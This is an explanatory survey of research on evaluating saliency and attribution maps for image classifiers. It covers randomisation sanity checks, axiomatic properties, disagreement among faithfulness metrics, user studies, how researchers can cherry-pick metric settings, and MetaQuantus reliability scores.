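In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues found that randomisation and faithfulness tests ranked attribution methods in opposite orders. To test faithfulness, they replaced the most highly attributed regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded how the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but worse when the researchers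 randomised the network.

One reason lies in the similarity measure. Researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. Part of its formula is

(2 × covariance of the patches + C) / (sum of their variances + C)

where C is a small constant. If both variances are 1, C is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.5, this part equals 0.50. If the covariance is 0, it drops to 0.005. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about 0, so pure noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps them pass. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since two random orders are uncorrelated.

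The other reason is that randomising from the output downwards leaves the early layers trained. If those layers don't respond to a plain patch of the image, such as the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. A correct map therefore gives that patch no attribution in either case. When Binder and colleagues randomised the top layers of VGG-16, LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, and ignored the lake and the grass.

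Strong signals also tend to stay strong after randomisation. If two groups of activations of the same size feed into a neuron with random weights, and one group is at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much as the stronger one when the stronger one's contribution is positive, according to a theorem in the paper. In ResNets, skip connections add to the problem by carrying signals around the randomised layer. After the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been less faithful than one that changed a little.

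Most of the paper's authors helped invent LRP, one of the methods the test penalises, but readers can check the argument about noise themselves. The conflict with the blurring test is weaker evidence, because faithfulness tests have their own biases, including one towards compact maps. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are imperfect.

They accept that a map should respond to the network's parameters, but they advise using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) uses a threshold in this way. It counts a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer lowers SSIM below 0.99, then averages over all layers. The threshold doesn't solve the problem with noise, which would pass easily.

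### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues propose two replacements, which they first presented in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023).

**Smooth MPRT** computes maps for many noisy copies of the image and averages them before comparing the trained and randomised networks:

smooth MPRT = similarity(average E for the trained network, average E for the randomised network)

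The test randomises the layers from the input upwards, so no trained early layers remain below the random ones. The scores settle at about 50 copies. Averaging over the copies removes much of the random variation that had made gradient maps differ so much after randomisation. The similarity scores of gradient maps therefore rose strongly, which counts against them. The scores of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP barely changed.

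However, smoothing narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If smoothing removes most of the noise, noise explains only about a tenth of that gap. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing also makes the test score a cleaner map than the one a user would see.

**Efficient MPRT** drops the comparison between maps. It measures the complexity H of each map before and after randomising the whole network:

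efficient MPRT = (H after − H before) / H before

A positive score means that the map became more complex, as the researchers expect when the network no longer contains any learned information.

Here H is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values, which differs from the entropy used as a complexity score. For the map 0 0 0 1, three pixels fall in one bin and one in another, so H = −¾ ln ¾ − ¼ ln ¼ = 0.56. All the pixels of a uniform map fall in one bin, so H is 0, although its complexity score is the highest possible.

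The histogram keeps random noise from scoring well, because noise is about equally complex before and after the network is randomised. But it ignores position. If randomising the network changes the map from 0 0 0 1 to 1 0 0 0, H stays at 0.56 and the score is 0. Efficient MPRT would therefore fail to detect a method's response to the network if the method only highlights different pixels.

Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient test to ten attribution methods and a random control, using LeNet on two simple datasets and VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The rankings differed considerably from those of the original test, and no method was best throughout. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the 2018 result. The random control ranked lower than before, as it should, but LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad sometimes fell slightly below it.

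They also used MetaQuantus to measure the reliability of the three tests on a scale from 0 to 1, in 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods. Each of the new tests beat the original in 12 of the 16. The average scores were 0.65 for the efficient test, 0.62 for the smooth test and 0.61 for the original, so both improvements are small.

Hedström and colleagues report that the maps from every method they tested change to some degree when the network is randomised, so every method passes a simple yes-or-no test, including Guided Backpropagation, which failed in 2018. The two results are compatible if Guided Backpropagation's maps change only slightly, or mainly when the early layers are randomised. Anyone reporting a pass or failure should therefore state how large a change counts as a pass and which layers were randomised.

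Randomising a model's weights is still useful for finding gross failures. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' tests on brain scans, Layer-CAM's maps hardly changed when the weights were random, which is reason to be suspicious of the method there even without a precise ranking.

### Axiomatic scores

**Completeness**, which Integrated Gradients guarantees, means that the attributions add up to the change in output from a reference image x′:

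Σ eᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the reference, but it allows any division of that total among the inputs. For the model f = 4a + 3b + 2c + d, with all inputs equal to 1 and a reference of zero, the difference is 10. The correct map 4 3 2 1 adds up to 10, but so do the reversed map 1 2 3 4 and the map 0 0 0 10.

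**Non-sensitivity** requires a pixel to have zero attribution exactly when it has no effect on the output:

non-sensitivity = number of pixels with zero attribution or no effect, but not both

A lower score is better. Hedström and colleagues describe the metric more loosely, as whether total attribution is proportional to the evidence at the output. The result also depends on how the evaluator tests for an effect, because changing one pixel at a time can miss the effect of pixels that duplicate each other.

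**Input invariance** adds a constant s to the input and requires the map to stay the same, provided that the model's output does:

E(x + s) = E(x)

The model f(x) = 2x outputs 2 at x = 1. If we add 3 to the input and change the model to 2x − 6, the output is still 2. The gradient is 2 both times, so it passes. Gradient × Input rises from 2 to 8 and fails. Integrated Gradients also rises from 2 to 8 if the reference stays at 0, but it remains 2 if the reference shifts by 3 with the input. For Integrated Gradients, this metric therefore tests the choice of reference.

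Several methods satisfy some of these properties by construction:

| Method | Completeness | Zero for pixels with no effect | Input invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient × Input | Only in some networks | Yes | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | If the reference moves too |
| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Yes | If the baseline moves too |

Gradient × Input is complete for a network that has no bias terms and whose only activation function is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so f(x) equals the sum of each input times its gradient. Adebayo and colleagues note that in these networks one version of LRP gives the same map as Gradient × Input. LRP's attributions also add up to the output score when its rules hold exactly.

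An evaluation that includes completeness therefore gives Integrated Gradients and Shapley values full marks on that criterion whatever the network has learned, because their formulas guarantee it. It marks the plain gradient down for lacking a property the method was not designed to have. Treating this difference as evidence about which map is more faithful would be circular.

The test for zero attribution has a similar bias, but only in one direction. Binder and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LRP are all designed to give little or no attribution to pixels the model doesn't respond to. LRP doesn't always do this, as Rao and colleagues showed by building a network with cancelling copies. Integrated Gradients does, but it breaks the other half of the rule by also giving zero attribution to pixels the network relies on when they match the reference.

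Completeness is more useful for checking software. Integrated Gradients approximates an integral with a finite number of steps, and the gap between the sum of the attributions and the correct total shows how large the error is. When Peter and colleagues got nearly unrelated Integrated Gradients maps from Captum and Zennit, adding up the attributions could have shown whether either library's map had the wrong total. This check only works on the raw map, because taking absolute values or rescaling changes the sum.

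### A useless map that passes most of the tests

The constant map fails randomisation tests, but combining the categories is still not enough, because a slightly more elaborate method passes most of them. This method hashes the network's weights and the class label into a single number, uses that number to choose one pixel, and gives that pixel the whole difference f(x) − f(x′) and every other pixel zero.

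The map is as sparse as possible and satisfies completeness exactly, even though the chosen pixel's position has nothing to do with what the network used. Small changes to the image never move the pixel, and its value changes only as much as the output does. In a photograph, randomising the weights or switching the class almost always changes which pixel is chosen, so the method passes both the original MPRT and the random logit test.

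Efficient MPRT would give this map a score of 0, because the histogram has the same shape before and after randomisation. Non-sensitivity would penalise the map, because it gives zero to every other pixel that affects the output. Most faithfulness tests would also penalise it, because removing one arbitrary pixel from a photograph rarely changes the prediction.

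## Do the metrics agree on which attribution method is best?

Several research teams have scored the same attribution maps with many metrics and compared the resulting rankings. Some disagreement is harmless because the metrics measure different properties. For example, RISE is stable but not sparse and LIME is the reverse, so a robustness metric and a complexity metric should rank them in opposite orders. Disagreement is more worrying when two metrics meant to measure faithfulness rank different methods first, because either one of them responds to something else or "faithfulness" covers more than one property.

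### Reliability tests from psychology

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) evaluated the metrics with methods from psychology, where tests also have to measure traits that nobody can observe directly. They trained one small convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods: the gradient, Gradient × Input, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives only positive attribution). They used an edge detector as a control.

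All three metrics were meant to measure faithfulness. Two remove up to 100 pixels, one starting with the most relevant and the other with the least relevant, and average the drop in class probability over the steps. Tomsett and colleagues computed the third, faithfulness estimate, on 100 randomly chosen pixels.

They first checked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between images, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

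alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

An alpha of 1 means the rankings are the same on every image, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when the edge detector was excluded, because the edge detector was easier to rank consistently than the real methods. For faithfulness estimate, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

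With 10,000 images, the average scores were still very precise, so a low alpha doesn't make a ranking by average score wrong. But the method with the best average may easily score worse than another on the next image, which is a problem for a doctor interpreting one particular scan.

The metrics also disagreed on average. Gradient × Input ranked best when the researchers removed the most relevant pixels first and filled them with the dataset's mean colour, but worst when they removed the least relevant pixels first. In the latter test, deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which has no access to the network, scored best.

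Tomsett and colleagues give two likely reasons. The first is that filling the pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible. Methods that highlight edges therefore do badly when the test removes those pixels first, and do well when it starts with flat areas, which contain little information. The second is that Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP produce negative attributions, and the test that starts with the least relevant pixels removes the most negative ones first. Removing evidence against a class can hardly raise its probability if the network is already certain. This network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than random removal.

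Filling with random colours instead of the mean also changed the ranking, with DeepSHAP replacing Gradient × Input at the top when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Across images, that test's scores had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 with faithfulness estimate, depending on the attribution method. These are disagreements between metrics of the same property. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that their study, which used one small network, can show that such disagreements occur but not how common they are.

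### Fourteen metrics on nine methods

Stassin and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2023, with 14 Quantus metrics from four categories and nine attribution methods. They explained the predictions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and of another ResNet-50 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. They averaged each method's scores on each metric, then computed Kendall's rank correlation between metrics. They treated two metrics as potentially redundant if their correlation was above 0.9, which means that the two metrics ordered more than 95% of the pairs of methods the same way.

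| Two metrics | Category | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and entropy | Complexity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Max-sensitivity and avg-sensitivity | Robustness | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Parameter randomisation and random logit | Randomisation | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate | Faithfulness | 0.82 | 0.73 | Not significant |

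The strongest agreement is between metrics that calculate almost the same thing, such as max-sensitivity and avg-sensitivity.

Metrics from different categories showed no significant correlation on ImageNet, which is harmless. It is a problem, however, that no two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated in all three settings.

The same faithfulness metric can even rank methods differently depending on the baseline, meaning the pixel values that replace the removed ones. Stassin and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on ResNet-50 with black, white and two kinds of random replacement pixels. Selectivity gave similar rankings each time, with correlations above 0.85, perhaps because it removes whole patches of 14 by 14 pixels. For pixel flipping and Monotonicity Arya, the correlation between the rankings from two baselines sometimes fell below 0.2, so changing the baseline may produce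 an almost unrelated ranking.

They also scored three dummy maps that contain no information about the network: random noise, an edge detector's output and a smooth blob in the centre of the image. All three should rank near the bottom on faithfulness, but none of the faithfulness metrics ranked them there on every model and dataset. With ResNet-50, random noise ranked well on pixel flipping and Selectivity, which fits the advantage that scattered dots have in removal tests. The central blob ranked best on Monotonicity Arya with one dataset and worst with another.

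In the other categories, the dummy maps mostly scored as expected. The blob never changes, and max-sensitivity and avg-sensitivity correctly ranked it as the most stable map. But the edge detector was among the best methods on the local Lipschitz estimate, even though edges shift when the image changes. Stassin and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer the two sensitivity metrics.

### Seventeen methods and three kinds of data

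*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a much larger benchmark that covers images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which store a shape as a set of points in space. It uses three datasets and three model architectures for each kind of data, and tests 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. Not every method works on every model, which leaves 7,560 combinations of dataset, model, method and metric, with an average of 50 scores each.

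To measure disagreement, they ranked the methods on each metric and calculated how much each method's rank varied across the metrics in a category. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17 would have a standard deviation of 4.9. The table shows the robustness ranks of two methods on images. Expected Gradients is another name for GradientShap.

| Robustness metric | Integrated Gradients | Expected Gradients |
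|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 1 | 9 |
| Max-sensitivity | 1 | 7 |
| Continuity | 13 | 6 |
| Relative input stability | 11 | 1 |
| Relative output stability | 12 | 1 |
| Relative representation stability | 12 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Standard deviation | 5.2 | 3.3 |

The ranks of Integrated Gradients aren't random, but they vary more across the six metrics than random ranks would. It is first on two metrics and 11th or lower on the other four, so its mean rank of 8.3 doesn't describe its result on any of them. The three relative stability metrics agree almost perfectly, probably because their formulas are so similar.

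Ranks vary just as much across the faithfulness metrics. On images, occlusion ranks second on faithfulness correlation and 16th on pixel flipping. A method that combines LRP with a transformer's attention ranks first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others.

Klein and colleagues then tested how often a method's ranks vary significantly less than random ranks would. They did so in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% for occlusion, Gradient × Input and two other methods. A method's ranks can also be consistent because most metrics rank it low, as with KernelSHAP, whose median faithfulness rank on images was 15th out of 17.

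No single dataset or architecture caused the disagreement. Each comparison stayed within one category, so the metrics again disagreed about the same property. Only the three complexity metrics gave nearly the same rankings. Klein and colleagues still distrust those rankings because the formulas ignore where the pixels are. A compact Grad-CAM patch can count as more complex than a few scattered dots, although most people would find the patch easier to read.

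Klein and colleagues propose a ranking procedure that doesn't depend on the metrics' units:

1. Standardise the scores on each metric and take each method's median over the examples, separately for every dataset and model.
2. Average these medians and rank the methods on each metric.
3. For each category, report a method's mean rank, median rank and the standard deviation of its ranks.

The standard deviation shows when an average hides a split like that of Integrated Gradients. The researchers recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it consistently ranks near the top on faithfulness and robustness. But on images it comes last on all three complexity metrics, so they give complexity no weight in this recommendation. This is reasonable given their objection to those metrics, but someone who needs simple maps might choose another method.

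### Documents instead of photographs

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of similar breadth, found more agreement. It applied 13 attribution methods and 17 metrics to four models that take in a document page's text and layout and, in some cases, its image. It covers eight datasets and three tasks, including labelling the individual pieces of information on a page.

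They summed every method's attributions over whole words in the text and patches in the image, which makes for a fairer comparison between methods that produce fine detail and those that produce coarse blocks. To choose baseline values, they replaced random parts of the documents with each candidate value and measured how well the model still performed.

Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately to strongly with one another, as did several complexity metrics. Occlusion was the most faithful and interpretable method overall. Two faithfulness metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, gave unreliable results, so metrics for the same property still did not all agree. Using common units may have helped the other metrics agree, but documents differ from photographs in many other ways that could also explain the agreement.

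Occlusion also has a built-in advantage in removal tests, because it computes its attributions in almost the same way that faithfulness estimate checks them.

In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, which used photographs, different methods scored best on localisation, robustness and sparseness. The two faithfulness metrics also gave mismatched results. Grad-CAM had the highest faithfulness estimate on ResNet-50, at 0.23, but its faithfulness correlation was only 0.02. Neither metric showed a statistically significant difference between the methods, though faithfulness estimate came close, with a p-value of 0.055 after correction for testing five metrics.

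### Should two faithfulness metrics agree?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that some of this disagreement is legitimate. They say the usual definition of faithfulness leaves the evaluator to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

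One of their examples is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a model refused a loan because of a low income and a large debt, either of which would have been enough. A notice that lists only the debt passes a sufficiency test, because the debt alone would have led to the refusal. It fails a comprehensiveness test, which checks whether the decision changes when the listed reasons are removed. An applicant who paid off the debt would still be refused because of the low income, so comprehensiveness seems more important for someone deciding what to change.

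Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that evaluators should justify their choice of metric by what the explanation is for.

This convincingly explains why deletion and insertion can rank different methods first when features overlap, but it doesn't justify every disagreement between metrics. Random noise isn't a faithful explanation for any sensible purpose, and few users have a reason to prefer white replacement pixels to black ones. Two metrics should agree when they test the same claim about the model in comparable ways.

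A moderate correlation is therefore hard to interpret. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes turning an explanation into a simple predictor and testing how well it reproduces the model's outputs on new inputs. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, this test's ranking of four methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with the ranking from the faithfulness correlation metric. The disagreement could come from noise, flaws in either metric or a real difference in what the metrics measure.

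### Three rules, three winners

When metrics disagree, researchers often combine the scores into a single number. The results for ViT-B/16 in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues show how much can depend on the rule. Here are three of their methods on three metrics:

| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
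| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 | 0.706 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 1.677 | 0.870 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.699 | 0.406 |

Each method is best on one metric. Three common ways of averaging the scores give three different winners:

| Rule | Grad-CAM | LIME | SmoothGrad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the raw scores, with max-sensitivity counted as negative | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | SmoothGrad |
| Rescale each metric from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), then average | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.33 | Grad-CAM |
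| Average the ranks (lower is better) | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.33 | LIME |

Max-sensitivity mostly determines the raw average because its values are the furthest apart. Rescaling removes this effect but stretches the small differences in the pointing game, so that 0.93 becomes 1 and 0.85 becomes 0. Ranking discards the size of the differences, which favours LIME because it is never last.

The rescaled scores also depend on which methods are compared. Without SmoothGrad, LIME beats Grad-CAM 0.67 to 0.33, even though neither method's maps have changed.

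Adding a redundant metric can change the winner too. Suppose we add entropy and its rescaled scores are identical to those for sparseness. LIME then overtakes Grad-CAM by 0.62 to 0.57, because sparseness now counts twice. Similarly, a plain average over all the metrics in Quantus would give faithfulness four times the weight of complexity, because faithfulness has more metrics. Averaging within each category first would prevent both problems, but metrics can also overlap within a category. Many of LATEC's 11 faithfulness metrics are removal tests, so its mean faithfulness rank favours methods that do well on removal.

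Weighting the categories equally is also a choice. If localisation counts twice as much as each of the other two, Grad-CAM and LIME tie with an average rank of 1.75.

On this network, the plain gradient is worse than LIME on all three metrics, so anyone who cares only about these metrics can discard it without deciding how to weight them. For the three remaining methods, a minimum requirement may be easier to defend than a set of weights. A user who needs stable maps could require a max-sensitivity below 1, which only SmoothGrad meets. Another user might insist on a pointing game score of at least 0.90 and choose Grad-CAM. In both cases, readers can see what the user wanted and disagree with it, which is harder with a single combined score. None of the three metrics measures faithfulness, so no combination of them could identify the most faithful method.

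### Do better scores help people?

Many users want an explanation to help them decide whether to trust a prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 members of the public. Participants saw a photograph, the label chosen by a ResNet-34 and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw one kind of visual aid:

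- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small areas that best preserve the class score;
- a map from a salient-object detector, which highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier;
- the three most similar training images with the predicted label.

The researchers used ordinary ImageNet photographs and a harder set of 120 dog breeds. In each set of 450 images, the network had labelled a third correctly and a third wrongly, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to fool it. The average accuracy of the participants was:

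| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, even though the salient-object detector uses no information from the classifier. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone. On the altered dog pictures, explanations tended to make people accept the network's wrong labels.

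The heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in practice. People with heatmaps then reached up to 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence score. But the salient-object detector also helped here, so some of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object.

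The researchers tested whether automatic scores predict usefulness by comparing each map's localisation scores with people's accuracy on that image, using 150 correctly classified images from each set. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.22 for IoU. In all other cases, it was between −0.12 and 0.07. People often gave the right answer even when the map had missed the object.

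These correlations may be too low, because as few as two people saw some combinations of image and map, which makes the accuracy for a single image very noisy. The test also included only two attribution methods and no faithfulness metrics. Still, the results don't support the idea that a map with a better pointing game score is more helpful. There is no strong reason to expect that it would be, since people can usually find the dog in a photograph themselves and need help deciding whether the predicted breed is right.

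Eleven experts, all machine-learning researchers, got similar results. The six who saw similar training images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%. The groups are too small for a precise comparison.

Later research on other kinds of explanation has found similar results. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studies explanations that describe how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. It compares seven automatic metrics with people's ratings and finds that the correlations vary in strength and direction between datasets. No metric, and no consistent combination of metrics, reliably predicts the ratings.

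Ratings are a weak measure of quality. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations make users more satisfied, whether or not they are correct, so showing that users prefer an explanation to none proves little. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* warns that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a model. Measuring how often people make the right decision, as Nguyen and colleagues did, avoids relying on their impression of the explanation.

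## Can the evaluation itself be tested, or manipulated?

Researchers who want a particular attribution method to score well could try many metric settings and publish only the most favourable result. In 2024, Wickstrøm and colleagues did this deliberately, using only settings already common in the literature. They used removal metrics scored by the area under the output curve, where lower is better.

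They varied three settings:

- **Pixels replaced per step:** 14, 28 or 56 for small images, and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet photographs.
- **Replacement:** uniform noise, Gaussian noise or blur.
- **Normalisation of the map:** on or off.

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, few enough to try them all.

### Searching for a winner

The first kind of search looks for the setting that gives a single method its best score. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it lowered LRP's score from 25.20 to 7.86. Part of that drop may be arithmetic, because if the area is counted in steps, replacing twice as many pixels per step roughly halves it even though the map is the same. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn against comparing these scores between methods, since each method may have a different setting.

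The second kind compares all the methods under the same setting and looks for the one that most favours a chosen method. If F is the score and higher is better, the search maximises

F(chosen method) − Σ F(other methods)

Changing one setting from uniform noise to blur changed which method ranked first on MNIST. With uniform noise, Saliency (the size of the gradient) came first with 20.23, ahead of KernelSHAP with 23.94 and LRP with 25.19. With blur, LRP came first with 19.31, ahead of Saliency with 22.96 and KernelSHAP with 24.87.

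On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, any of the three methods could be made to win:

| Setting chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (starting setting) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

LRP clearly falls from first to last. Saliency and KernelSHAP differ by only 0.4 in the last two rows, which could be noise in a test on 500 images.

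The results were harder to manipulate on the other datasets. The search meant to favour KernelSHAP failed to make it win on MNIST, and Saliency won every comparison on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Saliency also stayed first on ImageNet, but that search shrank the gap between the best and worst methods from 3.6% to 1%. Someone who wanted to hide a rival's lead could then report that the methods performed about equally well.

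### Averaging over the settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues' remedy is to use every accepted setting. Their Mean Resilience Rank ranks the M methods under each setting, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, and averages the results:

Mean Resilience Rank = average over settings of (rank / M)

In the two MNIST settings above, Saliency ranks 0 and 1, so its score is (0 + 1)/2 ÷ 3 = 0.17. LRP ranks 2 and 0 and scores 0.33, and KernelSHAP ranks 1 and 2 and scores 0.50. Saliency has the best score because lower is better.

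The result depends on which settings count as acceptable. If we add two more kinds of blur that give the same ranking as the first, LRP's average falls to 0.17 and Saliency's rises to 0.25, so LRP wins. Anyone who can choose the settings can therefore still influence which method wins, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. The rank also depends on which methods are compared.

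Running all 18 settings also takes much more computation. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each setting takes 448, 224 or 112 steps, depending on the step size. All 18 together take 4,704 steps per method, 21 times as many as the starting setting alone.

Across the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. The difference between LRP and KernelSHAP is negligible given KernelSHAP's standard deviation of 0.31.

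The ImageNet figures are hard to reconcile with the search results. Saliency had the best score in the starting setting and in all three settings that the searches chose, yet it had the worst Mean Resilience Rank. If the ranks came from average scores, Saliency would have to be last in at least eight of the other 14 settings, and the searches for LRP or KernelSHAP should have found one of them. Wickstrøm and colleagues may instead have ranked the methods on each image, which can give a different order. The ImageNet evaluation may therefore be easier to manipulate than the searches suggest.

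Publishing the results for all 18 settings would be more informative than publishing only the average. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting disagreements between metrics, and it makes sense to do the same for settings. The score could also be made less sensitive to the replacement, as Blücher and colleagues do by combining both orders of removal.

### Are localisation metrics harder to manipulate?

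Wickstrøm and colleagues say that localisation metrics are harder to manipulate because they usually have at most one setting, while faithfulness metrics have at least three. This is true of the formulas. For example, the pointing game has nothing to adjust once the map and target are fixed.

But the evaluator also has to prepare the map and choose the target. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of pooling the colour channels, which already gives 20 settings if the target can be a box or a mask. Pooling alone can change which method scores higher. Suppose an image has one object pixel and one background pixel. Method A gives the object pixel +4 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, and gives the background pixel 1 in every channel. Method B gives each pixel a single value, 3 for the object and 2 for the background.

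| Pooling for method A | Mass accuracy, A | Mass accuracy, B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the channels | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/5 = 0.60 | B |
| Largest absolute value | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 | A |

Faithfulness metrics still offer more freedom, since their users make choices about removal as well as the same choice about pooling. Wickstrøm and colleagues ran their searches only on faithfulness metrics, so they did not measure how much harder it is to manipulate a localisation score.

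### How MetaQuantus tests a metric

A metric can also be untrustworthy when nobody is trying to manipulate it. MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether a metric stays stable when nothing important has changed and reacts when something has. It has four steps:

1. Compute maps with several attribution methods and score them with the metric.
2. Make a small change that leaves the predicted class the same, such as adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel or multiplying the network's weights by random numbers very close to 1. Recompute the maps and scores.
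3. Make a disruptive change that alters the predicted class, using much stronger noise. Recompute the maps and scores.
4. Compare the new scores with the original ones.

The comparison uses two criteria. One, **intra-consistency**, concerns one attribution method's scores over many images. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. After a small change, the criterion is the average p-value, which should be high. After a disruptive change, it is 1 minus the average p-value.

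**Inter-consistency** concerns several attribution methods. After a small change, it is the share of cases in which a method keeps its rank on an image. After a disruptive change, it is the share of cases in which the score gets worse. The combined score, called meta-consistency, is the average of all four results:

meta-consistency = (intra, small + intra, disruptive + inter, small + inter, disruptive) / 4

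For Pixel-Flipping on ImageNet, changing the network's weights gave the four results 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863, which average 0.774. Changing the image gave 0.623, so the overall score was 0.70.

Hedström and colleagues checked the framework with a fake metric that always returns the same scores. It passes both tests with small changes and fails both with disruptive ones, so it gets 1, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. A real metric that scores 0.55 is therefore barely better than the fake one.

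The top of the scale is also hard to reach. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A metric with a little random variation would therefore get only about 0.875, even with perfect results on the other three criteria. Using p-values can also penalise a metric for harmless shifts in its scores. On MNIST, small changes to the image never altered the ranking of methods by entropy, so inter-consistency was 1.000. But intra-consistency was 0.009, presumably because the scores shifted slightly in the same direction.

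### Which metrics are reliable?

Hedström and Höhne co-authored both MetaQuantus and the work on manipulation, so tests by other researchers are especially useful. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, applied MetaQuantus to ten metrics on three collections of satellite images. They work at the same university as several Quantus developers but did not help build either toolkit.

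The table shows the average score of two metrics per category. The satellite column uses a partly different selection of metrics.

| Category | ImageNet | MNIST | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Randomisation | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Complexity | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Localisation | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Metric that never changes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

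Robustness and randomisation metrics do best in all three columns. Hedström and colleagues suggest this is because these metrics already include random changes and often average over several runs.

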